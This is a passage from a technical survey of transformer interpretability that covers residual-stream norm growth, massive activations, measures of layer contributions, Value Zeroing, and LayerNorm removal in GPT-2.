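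A more speculative idea is that a residual stream with a larger norm lets layers select from more nearly perpendicular directions. If so, the norm should grow faster in models with more heads, where each head has fewer dimensions. Changing the number of heads also changes how well the model learns, so even this test would be hard to interpret. For now, the evidence shows that the growth is largely built into the weights, but explanations of why training produces such weights are still hypotheses.

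### Massive activations

In GPT-2 XL, the first token, which marks the start of the text, does not follow the 4.5% rule. Its norm rises steeply in the early layers, stays far above that of the other tokens and declines after about layer 35. In many models of this kind, a few coordinates with enormous values cause the large norm. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer.

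| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | First token, first period or line break |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In each of these models, the massive activations occupy the same two coordinates regardless of the input. They appear abruptly. In LLaMA 2 7B they emerge in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then diminish. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the same jump in Qwen3 4B to layer 7. In that layer, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward sublayer has large gains on the coordinates where the first token is large, so it amplifies that token more than the others. The feed-forward sublayer then amplifies it much further, and the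 residual connection carries the result through the later layers.

The identity explains why the norm stays flat afterwards. If a stream has length 3,000, an update of length 30 at right angles to it increases the norm by only 0.15. To bring the norm down, the last layers must write vectors of comparable size in nearly the opposite direction. This is easier at the first position, because a first token that is always the same and cannot attend to any other token always has the same stream, so its length is predictable.

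#### What they do to averages

A single token of this kind can dominate an average over positions. In a hypothetical sequence of 100 tokens, the first has norm 2,622 and the other 99 have norm 20, which is about what a median coordinate of 0.2 implies for a vector with 4,096 coordinates. The mean norm is 46 and the root mean square is 263, but the median is 20.

The mean also distorts the growth. When the massive activation appears, the mean jumps from 20 to 46 even if the other 99 tokens don't change. If those 99 tokens later double in norm while the first token stays constant, the mean rises only from 46 to 66, an increase of 43% instead of 100%. A plot of means could show a sudden jump followed by slow growth in a model where nearly every token's norm grows steadily.

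Leaving out the first token solves the problem for LLaMA 2 13B, GPT-2 and MPT, where Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at that token. It is not enough for LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Phi-2, which also have them at punctuation marks. The position can also depend on how the input begins. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that Mistral 7B has massive activations at the first period if the text lacks the beginning-of-sequence marker. If the marker comes first, they occur at the marker instead. If it comes after the period, they occur at both. Researchers who measure norms should therefore say whether they included this marker. The median over positions is safer than a fixed rule about which token to drop, provided the input is long enough that only a small minority of tokens are affected.

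The median does not help with coordinates that are large at every position. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found such coordinates in GPT-2 Medium, with the most extreme values at the first token, and argued that their cause is separate from that of the attention models pay to that token. Sun and colleagues identified 10 such coordinates in LLaMA 2 7B and 25 in LLaMA 2 13B, none of which were the coordinates where massive activations occur. These coordinates increase the residual norm of most tokens, so one has to examine them separately, for instance by also reporting norms without the largest coordinates or after the next LN has applied its gain.

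Such checks changed the result for one of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues examined. Before any correction, that model appeared to be an exception to the pattern of correlated updates. When the researchers controlled for the first position, it fit the pattern too. All sixteen models also showed the pattern when the researchers rescaled every token's vector to the same length.

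## Comparing contributions between layers when the norm grows

At a growth rate of 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream is 4.7 times as large at layer 40 as at layer 5. If both layers add vectors of the same norm, their contributions are equal in absolute size, but layer 40's is smaller relative to the residual stream.

### Four yardsticks

Let $x_{l-1}$ be the stream that enters layer $l$ and $u_l$ the vector that the layer adds, so $x_l = x_{l-1} + u_l$. The stream after the last layer is $x_L$. The formulas apply to a single sublayer's update as well as to a whole layer's.

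| Yardstick | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw update norm | $\lVert u_l\rVert$ | How long a vector does the layer add to the final sum? |
| Relative update size | $\rho_l = \lVert u_l\rVert / \lVert x_{l-1}\rVert$ | How long is the update compared with the stream it joins? |
| Turning angle | $\theta_l = \arccos\dfrac{x_{l-1}\cdot x_l}{\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert x_l\rVert}$ | How far does the update change the stream's direction? |
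| Signed projection | $p_l = \dfrac{u_l\cdot x_L}{\lVert x_L\rVert}$ | How much of the final stream's length comes from this update? |

In a pre-LN model, the raw norms of updates can be compared across layers because every update enters the final sum at its original length, whereas post-LN shrinks early updates. But the raw norm ignores direction, so two long updates that cancel each other both count as large.

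The turning angle depends on the direction of the update as well as its relative size. If $\phi$ is the angle between the update and the stream, then

$$\tan\theta_l = \frac{\rho_l\sin\phi}{1+\rho_l\cos\phi}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The numerator comes from the part of the update at right angles to the stream, which turns it. The part along the stream only makes it longer or shorter. An update equal to half the stream has a relative size of 0.5 and a turning angle of zero.

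The signed projections of the initial embedding and all updates onto the final stream add up to its length. Dividing each projection by that length gives the normalized dot product that Mickus and colleagues used for the four terms in BERT. A negative value means that the update points against the final direction. A large positive value does not guarantee that the update affected the prediction, because the final LN cancels any change that only lengthens the stream. Measuring an update's effect on the score of a particular word requires the logit formula.

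### Why later sublayers respond to direction

Since LN cancels the length of the stream, a later sublayer's input depends only on the stream's direction (after mean subtraction, in the case of full LN). The turning angle is therefore the most direct measure of how much an update changes the next sublayer's input. Length still matters indirectly, because the longer the stream is, the less a given update can turn it.

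The angle measured on the raw stream is still an approximation, because each sublayer's LN also applies its own gain. Srivastava and Kanan projected the gain vectors of LLaMA 2 7B's feed-forward sublayers onto two dimensions and found that they trace an arc of about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last. About 1% of the coordinates account for this rotation. A change in those coordinates can therefore be large for one layer and small for another, even though the raw angle is the same.

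### Two examples at 4.5% growth

Suppose the stream has norm 100 at layer 5 and grows by 4.5% per layer. Its norm is then $100 \times 1.045^{35} \approx 467$ at layer 40 and, if the growth continues, 664 after layer 48. Suppose also that each layer adds an attention update at right angles to the stream, and that the feed-forward sublayers supply most of the growth. If each attention update is also at right angles to all later updates, the signed projection of the update $u_l$ onto the final stream $x_L$ is $\|u_l\|^2/\|x_L\|$.

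| Update | Raw norm | Relative size | Turning angle | Signed projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 10 | 10% | 5.7° | 0.15 |
| Layer 40, same relative size | 46.7 | 10% | 5.7° | 3.3 |
| Layer 40, same raw norm | 10 | 2.1% | 1.2° | 0.15 |

When the relative sizes are equal, both updates change the stream's direction by the same amount, but the later update is 4.7 times as long and has more weight in the final sum. By signed projection, it contributes 22 times as much, because this measure squares the ratio of the lengths. When the raw norms are equal, both updates have the same weight in the final sum, but the later one changes the stream's direction about a fifth as much.

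The context-mixing ratio follows the relative size. Suppose that the two updates of norm 10 come entirely from other tokens, and that the token's own part is simply the stream. The ratio is then

$$\frac{10}{10+100} = 9.1\% \text{ at layer 5}, \qquad \frac{10}{10+467} = 2.1\% \text{ at layer 40}.$$

If every layer in between also adds a context part of norm 10, the ratio falls steadily with depth even though the norm of the attention output stays the same.

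Plotting the norm of the context part alone, or the context ratio within the attention output without the residual, can distinguish a longer residual stream from a weaker attention output. Neither quantity would change in this example. The similar decline in BERT and RoBERTa suggests that both causes may be present in a real pre-LN model.

### Measurements in pre-LN models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts measured relative update sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families on ten grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the updates stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then becomes much smaller around the middle, with the sharpest drop in attention. It rises again in the last few layers.

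The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 show a similar drop, but Qwen 3 follows the pattern less closely. The relative size of late updates drops much less in its 14B model, and in its 32B model the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a few layers, and then stays mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it abruptly becomes positive. They interpret negative values as erasing existing features and positive values as strengthening them. They also note that an update can write a new feature while erasing or strengthening existing ones, and that the cosine does not reveal the new feature.

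Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located this change of sign in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared it with two criteria based on the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum. The other is the first layer whose five most likely words overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, as a percentage of total depth.

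| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Difference from final prediction halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Across all twelve models and three tasks, the cosine turns positive between 56 and 75% of depth, with one exception at 43%. The predictions settle later, so the start of a network's late phase depends on the measure. The logit-lens criteria can also be unstable. For one 1.5B model, the halving point is at 7% of depth on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on the other two tasks.

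Gahtan and colleagues give average relative update sizes for whole models. They first average the vectors of each passage over its tokens, then divide by the norm of the stream after the layer rather than before it. For comparison, the last column shows $1/\sqrt{l}$, which would be the ratio at layer $l$ if the stream consisted only of uncorrelated updates of equal length.

| Model | Layers | Measured average | Equal, uncorrelated updates |
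|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Simple accumulation would produce much of the decline from shallow to deep models, so the decline alone is weak evidence that deep models make poor use of their layers. Very different sequences of updates can have the same average, so the close match for some models does not mean that their updates are equal and uncorrelated. Other measurements in the same study suggest that the updates are correlated.

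In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) directly measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream, reasoning that LN makes direction the essential part of a hidden state. In Pythia 410M, most middle layers turn the stream by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees), while the first and last layers turn it by almost 90 degrees. An update must be at least 43% as long as the stream to turn it by 26 degrees, so these middle layers change it substantially. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the average angle in the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

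They also found that successive updates to the same token point in largely unrelated directions. Gahtan and colleagues report correlated updates, but they use a different measure of similarity. Their score compares how two layers' updates vary across passages, and it stays the same if either set of vectors is rotated. Two layers' updates can therefore be at right angles to each other and still vary with the same differences between passages.

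### Does a small relative update mean that a layer matters little?

In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge argue that a late layer can produce a sizable update and still have little effect, because the same vector changes the direction of the residual stream much less when the stream's norm is large. They see this as wasted capacity, since a late layer uses as much computation as an early one.

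Their remedy is an architecture that removes the part of each update parallel to the residual stream and scales the rest relative to the stream's norm. It outperforms standard transformers in their experiments, and the advantage grows with depth. This supports the view that weak updates in late layers limit pre-LN models. However, the architecture also centers the updates and adds learned controls on their size, so the larger changes in the stream's direction may not account for the whole improvement.

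The counterargument is that later layers do not respond equally to all directions. If a neuron in a later sublayer has input weights $w$, a small update changes its input by approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\; u_\perp\cdot(\gamma\odot w),$$

where $u_\perp$ is the part of the update at right angles to the stream and $\gamma$ is the gain of that sublayer's RMSNorm. The effect depends on how well the update matches the weights as well as on its length.

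In the example above, the update turns the stream by only 1.2 degrees. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, so LN gives every vector a length of 40 before the gain is applied. After this scaling, the update of norm 10 has a length of $40 \times 10/467 \approx 0.86$. A randomly oriented vector of length 40 typically has a component of about 1 in any given direction, so the update can be almost as large as the stream's existing component in the update's direction. A neuron that responds mainly to this direction would receive a very different input, while the inputs to most other neurons would barely change.

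A high similarity between neighboring layers is also weak evidence that a layer does little. Csordás and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between the streams at many neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 70B. But if 40 layers write updates of equal length, each at right angles to all earlier ones, the cosine between the streams before and after the last update is still $\sqrt{39/40} = 0.987$. Gahtan and colleagues make a similar point with their summary statistic, which estimates how many distinct states a network passes through. For such updates, its value is below 2 however many layers the network has.

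A small experiment shows that relative update size can track performance poorly. It used a 12-layer character-level model trained on Shakespeare, with the residual multiplied by a fixed factor before each addition.

| Factor on the residual | Relative update size | Validation loss after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.35 |

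The models with factors of 0.75 and 0.50 had the same average relative update size, but the first learned well and the second did no better than guessing from character frequencies. The standard model's final loss was poor because it overfit, and its best loss was 1.56 at step 1,500. A model with large relative updates can therefore learn well or fail to learn, at least when it is this small.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. Late layers thus seem to make mostly independent corrections to the current prediction. The experiment records the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so it can identify layers that matter at least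 occasionally, but it doesn't measure their typical importance.

Layers can also matter together even if each matters little alone. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that the middle layers behave like an ensemble, in which many similar layers make partly independent errors that average out. They fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers (the fitted exponent is $1.2 \pm 0.3$). Under this interpretation, removing one layer does little damage, but halving the number of layers would roughly double the depth-related loss. The data fit this idea well, but they don't rule out other mechanisms that produce a similar power law.

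*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why judging layers separately can be misleading. It treats a prediction as the average of the layers' contributions and proves that the prediction's squared error equals the layers' average squared error minus their diversity, which is how much the contributions vary around their average. If two layers score a word at 1 and 3 and the right score is 2, each has a squared error of 1, but their average is right. A layer that looks inaccurate by itself may therefore improve the result by correcting another.

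Late layers may also matter more for some inputs than for others. On Qwen2.5, Hu and colleagues found no sign that harder tasks use more of the network. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, repeated the relative-size and cosine measurements in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They measured at the final token of short family stories, from which the models had to infer how two people are related through a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers to shorter chains emerged several layers earlier than those to longer chains. The evidence is limited, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that averages over easy and hard tokens could hide layers that matter mainly for the hard ones.

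Some late layers also have a large effect on predictions but make them worse. In the same study, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on the longest chains at middle layers but only 10% at its output, perhaps because the prompts lacked the format it was trained on.

A residual stream with a large norm need not weaken late layers either. Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE replaces the separate gains with a shared gain that varies smoothly with depth, and applies it to both the input and the output of each sublayer. After training, it reduces the sublayers' inputs and amplifies their outputs. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times that of the corresponding standard model, and LayerRoPE matched the standard pre-LN loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. This is good evidence that growth itself is not the problem, but it doesn't show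 whether late updates need to grow as fast as the stream.

A small relative update leaves most of the stream unchanged, which limits how much an average later neuron can respond, but the layer may still be necessary.

### What to report

A comparison between layers should define its measure of contribution exactly. If an update has the same norm as the residual stream and is orthogonal to it, its relative size is 1.00 when divided by the stream's norm before the addition and 0.71 when divided by the norm after it. The definition should also specify whether "update" means the output of one sublayer or of the whole layer, since the attention and feed-forward outputs can partly cancel.

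The choice of token positions can change the result considerably. In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm of the first token increases by a factor of 310 at layer 2. When Gahtan and colleagues excluded that token, the gap between their summary and the value for perpendicular updates rose from 24 to 41%. Gemma 3 12B, the one exception to their pattern before any correction, moved from 18% above that value to between 27 and 42% below it. In Pythia 410M, the vectors for the first tokens of documents, about 0.4% of all tokens, barely change direction in the middle layers, unlike the rest. A study should therefore report the first position separately and say whether it averaged the vectors before measuring them or averaged the measurements of individual tokens.

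Comparisons also need to specify whether norms and angles are measured on the raw stream, after mean subtraction, or after the next LN has applied its gain. In models such as OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, which normalize sublayer outputs, the update should be measured after that LN, because the model adds the normalized vector to the stream.

At a minimum, a study should probably report the stream norm, the raw update norm and the cosine between update and stream, measured for each token and summarized by layer. For any single token, these three numbers determine the update's relative size and the angle by which it turns the stream. With a stream of norm 100, an update of norm 30 and a cosine of 0.2, the relative size is 0.3 and the angle is 15.5 degrees. If the cosine is −0.2, the same size of update turns the stream by 17.4 degrees. The signed projection also requires the final stream. For context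 mixing, a study should report the norm of the context part separately, so that readers can tell a weaker attention output from a longer residual.

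## Tests by intervention: removing values and removing normalization

A decomposition divides up an output the network has already computed. An intervention changes something inside the network, reruns the rest and compares the new output with the original. The results can disagree even when the parts of the decomposition sum exactly to the output, because LN recomputes the standard deviation during the rerun, while the decomposition holds it fixed.

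### How removing one component enlarges the others

Suppose a stream with three coordinates is the sum of $A = (12,0,0)$, $B = (0,3,0)$ and $C = (0,0,4)$. Its length is 13. An RMSNorm with a gain of one rescales it to length $\sqrt3$, and a word's score is the sum of the three normalized coordinates.

| Contribution to the score | Full stream | Without A, divisor fixed | Without A, divisor recomputed |
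|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Score | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Without A, the stream has length 5, so RMSNorm makes B and C 2.6 times as large as before. The decomposition attributes 1.6 of the score to A, but removing A lowers the score by only 0.1. A's attributed share and the drop in score from removing it can even have opposite signs. If A's coordinate counted half as much toward the score, the decomposition would attribute 0.8 to A, yet removing A would raise the score from 1.7 to 2.4.

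Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a general formula for this effect at the final LN. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, $s$ is the original score and $a$ is the component's credit, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)s \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,a .$$

Layer normalization divides the whole score, so a small change in the divisor can matter. Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it shortens the residual stream, and so reduces the divisor, by 2%. The remaining 14.5 then grows by about 0.3, so removing the head lowers the score by about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

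Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the feed-forward sublayer run in parallel, so only the final LN can respond to the head's removal. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the most credit, setting its output to zero always reduced the LN divisor, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so for 91% of them. Across several models, LN's rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's credit, though they regard this figure as directional rather than precise.

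Later layers can also change their outputs when an earlier layer is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. For most layers, the measured effect on the predicted word differed from the estimate given by a fixed-divisor decomposition. In some cases a later attention layer took over part of the missing function, and late feed-forward sublayers that had been counteracting the removed layer did so less. Rerunning the whole network after an intervention therefore can't show how much of the disagreement comes from LN.

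LN placement determines where the rescaling first appears. In a post-LN block, removing one source's vector rescales everything in the block's output, including the residual. In a pre-LN block, the other vectors in the raw stream keep their lengths, and only the inputs to later sublayers and the output layer are rescaled.

### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced Value Zeroing, an intervention confined to one layer. It works as follows:

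1. Run the layer normally and keep the attention weights and the output $x'_i$ of every token.
2. Choose a source token $j$ and set its value vector to zero in every head. The input vectors, the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, stay the same.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual additions, both LNs and the feed-forward sublayer. This gives a new output $x_i'^{\,\neg j}$ for each token.
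4. Measure how far each output has turned, using the cosine distance

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{x'_i\cdot x_i'^{\,\neg j}}{\|x'_i\|\,\|x_i'^{\,\neg j}\|}.$$

Repeating this for every source token fills a table of contributions for the layer.

Value Zeroing sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero, which removes exactly the vector $a_{ij}$ from the attention output. Norm-based analysis measures the length of this same vector. Deleting token $j$ from the input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern under study. Value Zeroing measures the effect of removing $a_{ij}$ after LN has recomputed its standard deviation and the feed-forward sublayer has processed the result, so it doesn't need to assume fixed normalization statistics.

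Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, using the post-LN layer equations and 4,276 sentences from BLiMP. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they masked "do". The model can choose between "do" and "does" only from the number of the cue word "pictures". BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning on half of the sentences. A good measure should therefore give the cue a large share in the masked token's vector. The baselines were random scores, attention weights, rollout, norms with and without the residual and LN, ALTI, the related norm-based method GlobEnc, and three gradient methods.

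Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing scores did at every layer of BERT. Attention weights did worse than random scores. The gradient methods highlighted the cue only in early layers.

Two further tests don't assume that the cue should score highly. The first used a simple classifier, trained on each layer's vector for the masked word, to check whether singular or plural was easiest to recover from the layers with high cue scores. The second measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped when a single input word was blanked out, and compared these drops with each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout. The table gives rank correlations for pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT, in that order.

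| Score | With classifier performance by layer | With the effect of blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norms, attention only | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual and LN | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing comes first in both columns, but the margins are modest. BERT-base has only 12 layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 in the first column could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.31 with the effect of blanking out words also leaves most of that effect unexplained.

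#### What happens to the residual

Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT mostly preserves a token's vector. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that this conflicts with their own results, which show clear use of context. They object that the residual dominates the context-mixing ratio, even though the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. They are right that the vector contains this context, but the ratio measures what a single layer adds, so the residual belongs in the denominator.

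Value Zeroing never removes the residual, even when $j = i$. In that case it removes only the part that token $i$ takes from itself through attention. The experimenters also scale each token's scores to sum to one before comparing methods. The scaled scores can rank sources and give their relative shares, but they don't measure how much context the layer mixes overall.

The unscaled distances depend on the length of the residual. In the earlier numerical example, a context term of norm 8 turned a residual of norm 27.7 by 16 degrees and one of norm 229 by 2 degrees. If one source supplies the whole context term and we ignore the feed-forward sublayer, removing that source gives a cosine distance of 0.039 for the shorter residual and 0.0006 for the longer one. For small angles, the distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the residual's length, so unscaled Value Zeroing scores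 from different depths of a pre-LN model are even harder to compare than norm ratios. Scaling each row to sum to one largely cancels this effect.

#### Values the model has never received

A zero value vector may be unlike anything the model encountered in training. If a head gives 60% of its weight to a token and the experimenter zeroes that token's value, the head outputs only the remaining 40% of the weighted average. The zeroing also removes 60% of the head's value bias, which is otherwise always present in full, so some of the measured change may come from the missing bias rather than from losing information about the token. Rushing and Nanda found that zeros change the final LN divisor more than other replacements do, and recommend avoiding zeros or freezing LN during the intervention. Using the average value vector instead would keep the bias intact, though an average can also be an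 unusual input.

### The homophone study in speech models

The original tests of Value Zeroing used post-LN encoders. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applied it to five pre-LN speech recognition models, using French homophones. *Livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books"), for example, sound the same, so a model that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" has to infer the plural ending from *les*. The researchers selected 1,000 recordings of this kind that all five models transcribed correctly.

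Speech models divide a recording into short frames, about 19 per word here. To remove a word, the experimenters zeroed the value vectors of all its frames. They then averaged the change over the target word's frames and compared the results with attention weights and with the 2020 norm-based score, which covers only attention.

In XLSR-53, a 24-layer encoder, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the cue contributed little more than it did in a version with random weights, except in a few late layers. Whisper's decoder generates the text one token at a time, and there the already generated cue contributed strongly to the target.

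A separate experiment supports this difference. Silencing the cue in the recording hardly affected Whisper's confidence in the target word, but blanking out the cue in the text the decoder had already written reduced that confidence considerably. In the encoder-only models, silencing the cue greatly reduced confidence in the target word.

Value Zeroing and the norm-based score largely agreed, although Value Zeroing indicated a stronger reliance on the cue in Whisper's trained decoder. Some agreement is expected in a pre-LN layer. If a source's vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing a longer vector turns the stream further. Norms and cosine distances therefore rank such sources in the same order, unless the feed-forward sublayer changes it.

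The study shows that both measures can identify relevant words in pre-LN models. It does not show whether these models mix less context than post-LN models, because it includes no post-LN model. The norm-based score leaves out the residual, and the experimenters scaled both measures to sum to one across the words of a sentence, which removes any effect of a large residual norm on the total. Agreement between the measures therefore supports using norms to rank sources within a layer, but does not show whether the low context-mixing ratio of a late pre-LN layer corresponds to a small effect.

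### Removing LN from GPT-2

Another kind of intervention makes the fixed-statistics assumption true by changing the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replace each LN with

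$$\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta ,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, set to the average standard deviation over tokens at the moment of replacement.

Replacing every LN at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues replace them gradually while continuing to train on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They start with the LNs before the feed-forward sublayers, then replace those that supply the queries and keys, then those that supply the values, working from the first layer to the last in each group. They replace the LN before the output layer last. They also add a training penalty to keep the standard deviations of different tokens' streams similar. The process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, at about half a million tokens per step.

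They also trained control models for the same number of steps with LN in place, to separate the effect of removing LN from the effect of further training. The table gives the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) on text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LN |
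|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Models without LN have a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the original models, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is 2 to 9% lower. Longer training did not close the gap to the controls. On the unfiltered Pile, very few sequences raised the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LN to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's.

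#### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution credits each component with its own effect on the output scores, as in the logit formula of Ferrando and colleagues. It keeps the final LN's divisor at its observed value. Baroni and colleagues compared this credit with the component's true direct effect. If $r$ is the final stream, $c$ the component's output and $W_U$ the output matrix, the two quantities are

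$$\text{DLA}(c) = \text{LN}_{\text{fixed}}(c)\,W_U, \qquad \text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U .$$

The second calculation removes the component only from the final stream and doesn't rerun any layers, so a difference between the two can come only from the final LN. The experimenters computed both for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the score of the correct next token. They define the error as

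$$\frac{\text{mean of } |\text{DLA}-\text{DE}|}{\text{mean of } |\text{DE}|}.$$

The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%), 58% in the control and zero in the model without LN. It must be zero without LN because the two formulas are the same when the divisor is constant. The control shows that further training alone doesn't reduce the error.

The 49% figure is the average error divided by the average true effect, so heads with large effects count more than heads with small ones, and a typical head's credit is not necessarily wrong by half. Suppose one head has a true effect of 10 and a credit of 9, and another has a true effect of 0.1 and a credit of 0.3. Their individual errors are 10% and 200%, but the combined error is 12%.

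Part of the error may also not affect predictions. Adding the same number to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Rushing and Nanda subtract the average score for this reason. Baroni and colleagues' formulas don't include this step, so a shift shared by all words' scores could contribute to the 49%. When Ferrando and colleagues apply their method to the difference between two words' scores, any shared shift cancels, so their error could well be smaller.

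GPT-2's "confidence neurons" show that a contribution can affect predictions even when direct logit attribution barely detects it. These neurons, in the last feed-forward sublayer, have large output weights, but their direct effect on every word's score is almost the same. They influence predictions by changing the length of the stream. A longer stream makes the final LN shrink all scores, which makes predictions less certain. Replacing the activation of any of the three main confidence neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LN.

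Removing LN did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect on the output of replacing an internal vector with its value from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues attribute the method's remaining errors to other nonlinear parts of the network.

#### A different model

Removing LN changes more than the model's formula. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. In the version without LN, it stays between about 300 and 500 across layers. The training penalty encourages this change, but it also occurred in runs without the penalty. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. The model without LN is also overconfident. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals. A decomposition that is exact in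 the new model may describe a somewhat different computation from the one in the original.

The paper's first version concluded that LN "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because every model was trained with LN before it was removed, and the largest has only 1.5 billion parameters. The models are also all pre-LN. In a post-LN model, tracing an early update to the output requires holding the statistics fixed at every later LN, and the 49% error at GPT-2's final LN can't be used to estimate how the errors would combine.

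## Changing only the placement: mathematical models and trained networks

In a mathematical model, researchers can change where LN acts and keep everything else fixed, which they cannot do by comparing BERT with GPT-2. They can come close by training several networks with the same recipe, although most of the designs they have tested differ in more than LN placement.

### The same force at two speeds

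Karagodin and colleagues study a transformer reduced to attention and the residual connection, with no feed-forward sublayers. Its query, key and value matrices are the identity, so attention pulls each token toward a weighted average of all the tokens. The researchers treat depth as continuous time $t$, with one layer equal to one unit of time.

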